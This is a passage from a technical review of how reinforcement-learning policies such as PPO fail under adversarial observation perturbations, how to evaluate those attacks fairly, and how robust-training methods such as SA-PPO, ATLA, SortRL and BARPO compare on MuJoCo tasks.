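| Return, random noise | 4,463 | 1,363 |
| Points lost to noise | 585 | 49 |
| Share lost to noise | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| Return, SA-RL attack | −213 | 1,079 |

Under random noise, the adversarially trained policy loses a smaller share of its return than standard PPO but earns less than a third as much. An engineer who expects only noise should prefer standard PPO, even though it ranks lower on the relative measure. Under the SA-RL attack, the adversarially trained policy is better on both measures.

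If an SA-RL attacker is present in a fraction q of episodes and the rest are normal, standard PPO averages 5,048 − 5,261q and the other policy averages 1,412 − 333q. Standard PPO therefore has the higher average return unless the attacker is present in more than about 74% of episodes. However, a real robot that runs backward might do damage that its return doesn't reflect.

### Weak attacks and gradient masking

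Even a good agent can score above 1 if the attack is weak. On Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues' standard PPO policy had an average return of 5,271 without an attack, 5,648 under random noise (a score of 1.07) and 5,495 under the critic attack (1.04). Returns without an attack had a standard deviation of 1,074 between episodes, so some of the apparent gain may be chance. The strongest attack lowered the same policy's return to 884, a score of 0.17.

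Another warning sign in the RoAd-RL results is that PGD, which is supposed to improve on FGSM, did less damage to the DQN agent on LunarLander. Mohan and colleagues take this to mean that a single step was enough to change the agent's actions, but their PGD settings may also have been weak. The attack takes ten steps of ε/10, so an input reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. If three of the ten steps go the other way, the input ends up 0.4ε from its true value, whereas FGSM moves it by the full ε. Larger steps, with the total change clipped to ε, would avoid this problem.

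Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients fail to point toward harmful perturbations that exist. Suppose a defence rounds each observation to one of 16 evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1. An input of 0.13 becomes 0.067, and a tiny change in the input doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero. But raising the input to 0.14 makes the result jump to 0.2. An attacker who follows the gradient misses this jump but may find it by trying a few values at random.

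*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking in neural networks as a matter of degree. One sign of masking is that black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks, though the paper calls this a crude test. The test is even cruder in reinforcement learning, because SA-RL can beat PGD without the policy's weights just by planning ahead. A better check is to compare attacks with the same goal. If a random search within the perturbation budget changes the policy's action more than PGD does, PGD is probably following poor gradients.

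Because learned adversaries depend on their settings, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* tested each method on each task against 2,328 attackers with different settings (1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 RS). Earlier papers used 30, 50 or 216. Each full set took about 1,382 CPU-hours, so most researchers will test fewer. They can at least report how many settings they tried and whether the worst-case return was still falling when they stopped.

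### Units, norms and sampled actions

RoAd-RL uses an l-infinity budget for agents with discrete actions and an l2 budget for those with continuous actions. With LunarLander's eight inputs, an l-infinity budget of ε allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to √8 × ε, or about 2.8ε. With Highway's 25 inputs, the maximum is 5ε. DQN therefore faces a stronger test than SAC on LunarLander at the same ε. SAC had the lowest score under PGD despite its smaller budget, so a matched test might make it look even worse.

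RoAd-RL also perturbs observations as they come from the environment, while the usual MuJoCo tests perturb rescaled ones. Suppose a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and its speed has one of 4 radians per second. The same ε of 0.05 then allows very different errors:

| Where the attacker applies ε = 0.05 | Error in angle | Error in speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw observation | 0.05 radians | 0.05 radians per second |
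| Rescaled observation | 0.01 radians | 0.20 radians per second |

The raw attack is five times as strong on the angle and a quarter as strong on the speed. The difference becomes extreme when an input hardly varies. If the input's standard deviation is 0.001, a raw error of 0.05 is 50 standard deviations, far outside the range of the training data. Testers can avoid confusion by reporting each input's budget in both physical units and standard deviations.

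A robustness score also depends on how the agent chooses its actions during the test. A small perturbation can switch a deterministic agent's action while barely affecting an agent that samples, but the reverse can also happen. If an attack lowers a policy's probability of pushing right from 0.99 to 0.60, the deterministic agent still pushes right every time, while the sampling agent's rate of left pushes rises from 1% to 40%.

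*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports training curves from stochastic policies and final returns from deterministic ones. A fair comparison evaluates and attacks the same kind of policy throughout, preferably the kind that will run in practice.

### Which agents and episodes count

RoAd-RL used only one trained agent per algorithm and task, and its three random seeds varied the test episodes. Its 600 episodes for each combination of agent, attack and defence therefore don't measure how another PPO agent would perform.

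When a study trains several agents, the choice of which one to report can affect the score as much as the attack does. Li and colleagues reported the median of 17 agents. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* screened its agents in two stages and reported the one that did best under attack. Both papers tested PPO with a penalty for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. On HalfCheetah, this method's worst-case return was 1,443 for the median agent and 3,796 for the selected one, even though the selected agent faced far more attackers. On Walker2d, the median agent did better, with 997 against 401 for the selected one. The papers also trained their agents differently, so selection is only one possible reason for the gaps.

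The 2026 paper reports interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and can therefore hide failures. If an attack makes a robot fall at once in 200 of 1,000 episodes, for a return of 0, and the other 800 each earn 5,000, the ordinary mean is 4,000. The interquartile mean is 5,000, the same as if the robot had never fallen, and only the standard deviation of 2,000 hints at the failures. One of the paper's robust policies has almost exactly these figures on Walker2d, with an interquartile mean of 4,849 and a standard deviation of 2,002, so readers also need the lowest returns to judge how badly it can fail.

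An average over tasks can also mislead, because one task can determine the ranking, as Ant did in the comparison of five algorithms. Recomputing the average with each task left out in turn shows whether this has happened.

### Budgets that hide the state

A low score can also reflect the size of the perturbation budget more than the quality of the policy. For example, two CartPole states might be identical except that the pole leans 0.04 radians to the right in one and to the left in the other. With ε = 0.05, an attacker can report an upright pole in both. The two states need opposite pushes, but a policy without memory has to respond to them in the same way. More generally, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can make two states look identical whenever their observations differ by no more than 2ε in every coordinate.

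How much an attack on an agent's observations matters depends on where it happens. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can lose nearly all its information and still recover, but if the attacker hides the agent's position on the bridge, crossing becomes almost impossible, however well the agent has trained. A robust agent can avoid the bridge if there is another route, but otherwise the attack has made the task unsolvable.

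The paper's remedy is to limit attacks by how much return they leave achievable. Let C be the best value an agent could achieve from a given state and action without an attack, and W the best it could achieve against the strongest permitted attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it could still achieve at least

W + α(C − W)

With C = 100, W = 20 and α = 0.6, at least 68 must remain achievable. The exact values are rarely known for a robot task, so the method estimates them with neural networks. In tests on a SAC agent in HalfCheetah, lowering α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. The experiments also showed that agents trained against perturbations of a fixed size were robust mainly to that size, so testing at only one budget can be misleading.

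The same idea helps to interpret a PPO score. Suppose an attack cuts a policy's return from 500 to 180, and the best possible policy could get only 200 under the same attack. The policy has lost 64% of its return, but a better policy could recover only 20 points. The best possible return is usually unknown, but if any policy does well at the same budget, the task is still solvable against the attacks that policy faced. On HalfCheetah with ε = 0.15, one robust version of PPO kept an interquartile mean return of about 4,800 against the most damaging of the 2,328 attackers. An impossible task is therefore unlikely to explain standard PPO's negative return at that budget.

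### Reward kept, safety lost

Return can also stay high while an agent becomes dangerous. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. In a 2022 safety study, Liu and colleagues trained agents with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts the penalty for cost during training. In the Run tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost when it goes too fast or crosses a boundary. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for circling but must stay within a safe region.

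One attack picks false observations that raise the agent's reward, which can push the agent past its safety limit. Suppose the best policy that respects the limit earns a reward of 561. Any policy that earns more must break the limit, so an attacker who raises the agent's reward above 561 also makes it behave unsafely.

The table gives average results for five trained agents per task, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

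| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

In four of the six tasks, the agent's reward rose while its cost increased sharply. On Car-Run, a score based on reward alone would be 1.11, which would make the attack look helpful. Such a score would be less misleading on the other two tasks, both Circle tasks, because the reward fell there.

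MAD, the attack that changes the policy's actions as much as possible, lowered the reward but barely raised the cost, probably because a robot that performs its task badly often stays away from the limit. On Car-Circle, MAD raised the cost less than random noise did. A safety test therefore has to count violations and use attacks designed to cause them.

### A checklist for claims about PPO

- **Competence:** Without an attack, does the policy earn far more than a random one?
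- **Use of observations:** Do its actions change when it receives observations from unrelated episodes?
- **Returns:** Does the author give the actual returns for each task, as well as percentages?
- **Attacks:** Did the tester try learned adversaries with many settings, and did they do more damage than random noise?
- **Budget:** Does the author state the norm and units, and can another policy still do the task at that ε?
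- **Actions:** Did the agent sample its actions or always take the likeliest one?
- **Agents:** How many agents did the author train separately, and is the reported one the median or the best?
- **Safety:** Did the tester count falls, collisions or broken limits as well as reward?

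## Why are PPO policies fragile, and what does robust training change?

Clipping keeps each PPO update small, but it does not make the finished policy robust to perturbed observations. The clip compares the old policy with the new one at the same observation. An observation attack exploits differences between one policy's actions at neighbouring observations, which PPO's objective does not limit.

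Suppose a CartPole policy pushes right with probability 0.60 at one observation and 0.050 at another whose angle differs by 0.05. An update raises the two probabilities to 0.66 and 0.055. Both new-to-old probability ratios are 1.1, inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO's clipping has no effect. The new policy is still 12 times as likely to push right at the first observation as at the second, and an attacker with ε = 0.05 can replace either observation with the other.

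Clipping also does little to restrict the final policy. If each update raised an action's probability by 20%, 16 updates would take it from 5% to more than 90%. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained their Hopper and Walker2d agents for 976 rounds of data collection and updating. They used c = 0.2 for both the fragile standard agents and the robust ones, so this clip range can produce either.

KL divergence causes a similar confusion. TRPO uses it to compare successive policies at the same observation, whereas robustness researchers use it to compare one policy's action distributions at two observations. Training can therefore keep successive policies very close and still produce a policy that reacts sharply to small input changes.

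### A bound on the loss of value

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a policy whose actions barely change between neighbouring observations can't lose much value. Let V(s) be the policy's value without an attack and V′(s) its value under the most harmful adversary. Then

max over s of [ V(s) − V′(s) ] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ of D(s, ŝ)

where ŝ is any false observation permitted in state s, and D(s, ŝ) is the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at s and ŝ. The constant is

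α = 2 × [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × max|R|

The proof uses the fact that a policy acting on false observations behaves exactly like some other policy acting on true ones, so an existing bound on the difference in value between two policies applies. The loss has an immediate part, because the agent takes worse actions, and a delayed part, because those actions lead it to different states. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the immediate part contributes 2 to the constant and the delayed part 19,800. The 2026 correction effectively multiplies the immediate part by 1/(1 − γ), which raises it to 200 and the total to 20,000, but the delayed part still makes up almost all of the constant.

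The three-state toy problem from the same paper shows how loose the bound can be. The best policy without an attack has a value of 100 in every state, and the adversary reduces it to 0. This policy acts differently in the first state than in the other two, so the largest D is 1 and the bound permits a loss of 19,802, about 200 times the actual loss. A policy that chooses by coin flip has D = 0, so the bound permits no loss, and the policy's value is indeed 50 with or without the attack.

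For neural policies, the bound has two further weaknesses. It depends on the most sensitive state, even if the agent almost never visits it. A large bound also doesn't mean that a policy is fragile, because a large change in the action may be harmless, as MAD's weak results on Walker2d showed.

The toy problem also shows that even a policy stored as a table, with one action per state and no neural network, can be fragile. No policy in this problem is best against attacks in every state. Always taking the first action gives worst-case values of 0, 100 and 100 in the three states, while the coin flip gives 50 in all three. Any change that raises the first policy's worst-case value in the state where it is 0 lets the adversary lower its value in the other two.

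### How far a Gaussian policy moves

Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a limit based on KL divergence: D ≤ √(KL/2). For a PPO policy with continuous actions, KL has a simple formula. Take one motor whose command has mean μ at the true observation, mean μ̂ at the false one, and the same standard deviation σ at both. For a command a, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities is

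[ (a − μ̂)² − (a − μ)² ] / 2σ²

KL is the average of this quantity over commands drawn at the true observation. On average, (a − μ)² equals σ², and (a − μ̂)² equals σ² + (μ − μ̂)². The σ² terms cancel, which leaves

KL = (μ − μ̂)² / 2σ²

If the noise is independent across motors, the motors' contributions add up. The table shows the result for a shift of 0.2 in one motor's mean command.

| Standard deviation of the command | KL | Limit on D from KL | Actual D |
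|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The network makes the same error in both rows, but KL is 25 times as large in the second because the policy acts less randomly, which makes the same shift easier to detect. If the agent always takes its mean action during the test, the motor command is off by 0.2 in both cases. KL therefore measures how distinguishable the two action distributions are, not how much harm the wrong command does. A policy can lower KL by shifting its mean less or by acting more randomly.

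In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019), Russo and Proutiere also found that smoother policies, which respond less sharply to changes in their input, are harder to attack. They proposed a penalty on sharp responses for DQN agents. They noted that an agent under attack no longer observes its state reliably, so it can benefit from memory.

### Training a smoother PPO policy

If sensitivity to the observation causes the losses, reducing it should raise the worst-case return. SA-PPO, the robust version of PPO that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a test of this idea. It keeps PPO's clipped objective and adds a penalty:

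κ × sum over visited states s of [ max over ŝ of KL( π at s, π at ŝ ) ]

For each recorded observation, the program searches the permitted perturbations for the one that most changes the policy's action distribution. It then updates the policy to shrink that change while still increasing the return through the ordinary objective, and the coefficient κ sets the balance between the two. The permitted perturbation grows from zero to its full size over the first three-quarters of training, which gives the agent time to learn the task.

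The program can account for the worst neighbour in two ways. It can search with noisy gradient steps, which find a bad neighbour but may miss the worst one. It can also use a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear functions with simpler bounds and computes an upper bound on the difference across the whole set of neighbours. The true maximum can't exceed this upper bound, so lowering the bound gives a stronger guarantee, but the bound may be far higher than the true maximum.

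The table compares standard PPO with the SA-PPO agents that used the relaxation. The KL columns give proven upper bounds, and the return columns give the lowest of the average returns under five attacks.

| Task | KL ceiling, standard | KL ceiling, SA-PPO | Lowest return, standard | Lowest return, SA-PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 32.16 | 0.12 | 733 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 31.56 | 0.10 | 914 | 2,076 |
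| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.53 | 884 | 4,690 |

The lower ceilings and higher returns fit the idea that sensitivity matters. But the Hopper policy didn't necessarily become 260 times less sensitive when its ceiling fell from 32 to 0.12. SA-PPO trained its network to have a low computed ceiling, while an ordinary network's ceiling can be far above its true sensitivity, even with the tighter method the researchers used to compute it. More random actions could also have contributed to the fall.

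The theorem also does not account for the improvement numerically. A KL of 0.12 limits D to about 0.25, but the bound is informative only when D is below roughly 0.005. The theorem gives a reason to try the penalty, but the evidence that it works comes from the attacks.

The agents trained with gradient search had higher worst-case returns than the relaxation agents on all three tasks. On Humanoid, the gradient-search agent earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 in the worst case, a loss of 8%. Standard PPO earned 5,271 without an attack. A lucky training run probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers trained at least 15 agents of each kind and the robust ones consistently did better. They had also retuned the learning rates to help standard PPO, which earned only about 2,000 on Humanoid with the published settings.

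However, these tests predate SA-RL and PA-AD, the learned adversaries that later produced the lowest returns. The 2021 follow-up dropped Humanoid, so the Humanoid figure of 6,074 may be too optimistic. On Walker2d, Li and colleagues later found a PA-AD adversary that cut an SA-PPO agent's return from 4,875 to 997. Standard PPO did worse, at 336, but the SA-PPO agent was still seriously vulnerable despite being trained with the penalty.

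### Training against a learned adversary

Another approach is to train the agent under attack. Early versions used the critic attack, which is weak against PPO. In the 2020 experiments, a Hopper agent attacked in half of its training steps earned a reward of only 174 even without an attack. A 2021 agent trained with the same kind of attack learned the task, earning 2,755. But this training did not protect it from stronger attacks, which reduced its reward to 291, below standard PPO's 636.

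ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, uses a stronger opponent. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2021 with this loop:

1. Freeze the adversary. The agent collects a batch of experience from false observations, and PPO updates the agent to raise its return.
2. Freeze the agent. The adversary collects its own batch, and PPO updates the adversary to lower the agent's return.
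3. Repeat, so that each keeps facing a newer version of the other.

The agent's value function has to use the false observations too. Training with the true states instead led to worse results.

The next table gives the 2021 results on the two tasks where standard PPO ended up with a negative return.

| Training method | Ant, no attack | Ant, lowest | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, lowest |
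|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with critic attack | 3,469 | −672 | 5,241 | 447 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a network that reacts too sharply to its input and a strategy that fails when observations are wrong. The smoothness penalty addresses the network, and ATLA mainly addresses the strategy. On Ant, the penalty alone improved robustness far more than ATLA alone, perhaps because 111 inputs give an attacker many small changes to combine. Using both methods together with memory gave the best results on both tasks, which suggests that standard PPO has both weaknesses.

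The methods also change how the agents move, so this separation is only approximate. SA-PPO's HalfCheetah agent earned barely half of standard PPO's natural return, and a slower robot may be harder to destabilize regardless of how its network responds. ATLA can also train a network to respond less sharply, since an agent that trains with false observations gets more reward if it ignores small errors.

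A stronger smoothness penalty is not enough on its own to make a policy robust. On Hopper, raising κ step by step never brought the agent's worst-case return up to that of the ATLA agents. At the largest value, κ = 1, the agent's return without an attack fell to 1,436. The policy has to respond to its observations to keep Hopper upright, so smoothing it beyond some point makes it perform worse.

The paper's text also says that ATLA without memory beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the paper's results its worst-case returns are lower than SA-PPO's, at 976 against 1,076 on Hopper and 2,213 against 2,908 on Walker2d. ATLA with memory did beat SA-PPO on both.

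Memory without robust training gave PPO no consistent benefit, but it can help a lot when the agent plans for the attack. In the 2021 grid example, with the adversary held fixed, an approximate planning program found a controller with eight memory states that avoided the traps and earned nearly the full reward. However, the controller was designed for that one adversary, and a new adversary trained against it might attack it more effectively.

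### Limiting sensitivity by design

SA-PPO discourages sharp responses but can't rule them out. SortRL, the method introduced in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024), limits this sensitivity in the network itself. Each unit adds a constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and combines them using fixed weights that sum to at most 1. None of these steps can enlarge the largest difference between two sets of inputs. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm, which means that if no coordinate of the observation changes by more than ε, no output score can change by more than ε.

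The network scores each action, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Suppose a CartPole network scores a right push at 0.70 and a left push at 0.46. An attacker with budget ε can lower the first score by at most ε and raise the second by at most ε. The gap is 0.24, so an attack needs a budget of at least 0.12 to change the action. In general, the action cannot change while the budget is below half the gap between the two highest scores. A program can compute this certificate from the scores, without searching for attacks.

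Even this network can't be robust everywhere, because neighbouring states sometimes need opposite actions. The gaps will always be small near the boundary between those actions.

Training this kind of network directly by reinforcement learning is difficult because its layers' outputs drift away from zero. Correcting the drift requires a stable average, but the observations keep changing as the agent learns. Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary policy with any algorithm and record its actions on clean observations. The SortRL network then learns to copy those actions and to widen the gap between its two highest scores where it already agrees with that policy. They found it more robust than earlier methods on classic control tasks and video games, especially against large perturbations.

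The teacher could be a standard PPO policy. If a SortRL student earned the same return as a fragile PPO teacher and kept it under attack, the teacher's fragility would come from how its network responds to observations between the clean ones, not from its behaviour on the clean ones. This test won't work for Hopper or Ant, because SortRL needs a discrete set of actions and those robots use continuous motor commands.

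### Two training objectives with the same optimum

If smooth, high-scoring policies exist, why does standard PPO fail to find them? Li and colleagues proposed an explanation in December 2025. They first restrict the attacker to false observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state. In CartPole, if the pole leans 3 degrees to the right, the attacker may report 2 or 4 degrees, since pushing right is correct for all three. An optimal policy then acts correctly on every false observation, so the policy that is best without attacks is also best under attack.

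This condition excludes the three-state problem, where the adversary swaps states that need different actions. Li and colleagues say most practical tasks satisfy it. This is more plausible for a game with a few possible moves than for a robot whose best motor commands vary slightly with every change of posture.

Training may not reach a shared optimum. Gradient methods stop at a stationary policy, where no small change in the weights improves the objective, and there can be many such policies. The standard objective depends only on the return on true observations, so it doesn't favor the robust ones.

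Training against the strongest adversary does favor such policies, but it often stops too early. On Ant, the resulting PPO agent earned 1,709 without an attack and 1,648 under the worst of six attacks. Standard PPO earned 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the worst one. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the damage from attacks, but it also cut the return without an attack by about two-thirds.

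Adversarial training can get stuck at a poor policy that standard training would move past. In an invented example, three neighbouring policies, A, B and C, have returns of 40, 60 and 100 without an attack, and 38, 10 and 90 under the strongest attack. Standard training climbs from A through B to C. Adversarial training that starts at A stays there because moving to B would lower its return under attack from 38 to 10, even though C is the best policy on both measures.

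In a problem with two states and two actions, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended in a low-value trap of this kind. They also proved that adversarial training approaches a stationary policy. The average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K updates, down to an error that depends on how close the adversary is to the strongest one. The proof assumes that gradients and the frequency of visits to each state change smoothly, that sampling noise is bounded, and that the attacker's problem is locally shaped like a bowl, with one clear lowest point. The last assumption fails for a nearly linear policy, because the worst perturbation lies at a corner of the budget.

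The claims that the stationary policies will be robust or low-scoring rest on the small problem and the robot experiments, not on the convergence theorem. In the robot experiments, the traps are an interpretation of the returns. The Ant agent may also make little use of its observations, which could be tested by giving it observations from unrelated episodes.

Training against a learned adversary does not always lead to such low returns, either. ATLA's Ant agent without memory earned a return of 4,894 without an attack, although its worst-case return was 33. ATLA's adversary has to learn alongside the agent, so it may have been too weak to trap the agent at low returns or to make it robust.

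### What a weaker adversary recovers

If training against the strongest adversary keeps the agent from reaching better policies, training against a weaker one might not. Li and colleagues propose BARPO, which trains against the false observation that most changes the agent's action distribution, as measured by KL divergence. SA-PPO searches for the same kind of observation but penalises the agent for acting differently on it than on the true one, whereas BARPO rewards the agent for earning a high return despite it. The full version of BARPO also mixes in the standard PPO objective.

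| Task | Strongest adversary, no attack | Strongest adversary, lowest | BARPO, no attack | BARPO, lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

BARPO recovered most or all of standard PPO's natural return on every task, and it had a higher worst-case return than the agents trained against the strongest adversary. On Ant, its return under its worst attack was about 1,200 points higher than the other agent's, even though it lost a larger share of its natural return (44% versus 4%).

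The paper also tested BARPO's two changes separately. The Ant results below include a few figures calculated from the percentage changes it reports.

| Adversary during training | Standard objective mixed in | Ant, no attack | Ant, lowest |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Strongest | No | 1,709 | 1,648 |
| Strongest | Yes | about 5,390 | 1,185 |
| Largest change in action | No | about 3,640 | about 2,650 |
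| Largest change in action | Yes | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Mixing in the standard objective was enough to restore the natural return, even with the strongest adversary. Most of the gain under attack came from using the weaker adversary. This supports the idea that an overly strong adversary hinders learning, but the effect depends on the task. On Walker2d, with the standard objective mixed in, switching to the weaker adversary raised the worst-case return by only 8%.

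Li and colleagues justify the weaker adversary with a theorem that links KL to lost value. The theorem applies to perturbations found by following the gradient of the value, and only while KL is far below 1. It does not guarantee that the largest change in action will be harmful, and on Walker2d that change often isn't. The evidence for BARPO is therefore mainly experimental, and its Hopper agent still lost 64% of its return.

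### PPO's share of the problem

Most of these causes are not specific to PPO. DQN, DDPG and SAC also train on clean observations without any term that makes neighbouring observations produce similar actions. Their networks can also react sharply to small changes in input, and they can learn strategies that fail when the state is observed incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the smoothness penalty to DDPG and DQN in 2020, which directly tests whether the fragility is specific to PPO. On Ant, with a budget of 0.2, the penalty raised DDPG's worst-case return from 142 to 2,007. The proved range over which an attacker might move each motor command fell from 1.39 to 0.06, out of a possible 2. A DQN agent playing *Pong* under PGD went from the lowest possible score to the highest. The penalty helped algorithms with and without a clip, with and without a replay buffer, and with deterministic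 and stochastic policies, so much of the problem must come from something they share.

PPO may still influence which of many possible policies training reaches. On Hopper, standard SAC scored 2,979 under the strongest attack in the 2025 comparison, more than BARPO's PPO agent scored in BARPO's own tests. Training on clean observations alone can therefore produce a fairly robust policy. But on Ant, standard SAC did worse than standard PPO, so neither algorithm reliably produces the more robust policy.

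A researcher could isolate the effect of clipping by training PPO agents with several clip ranges, keeping only those with similar natural returns, and comparing their sensitivity and worst-case returns. The same design would work for action randomness, observation rescaling and the number of passes over each batch.
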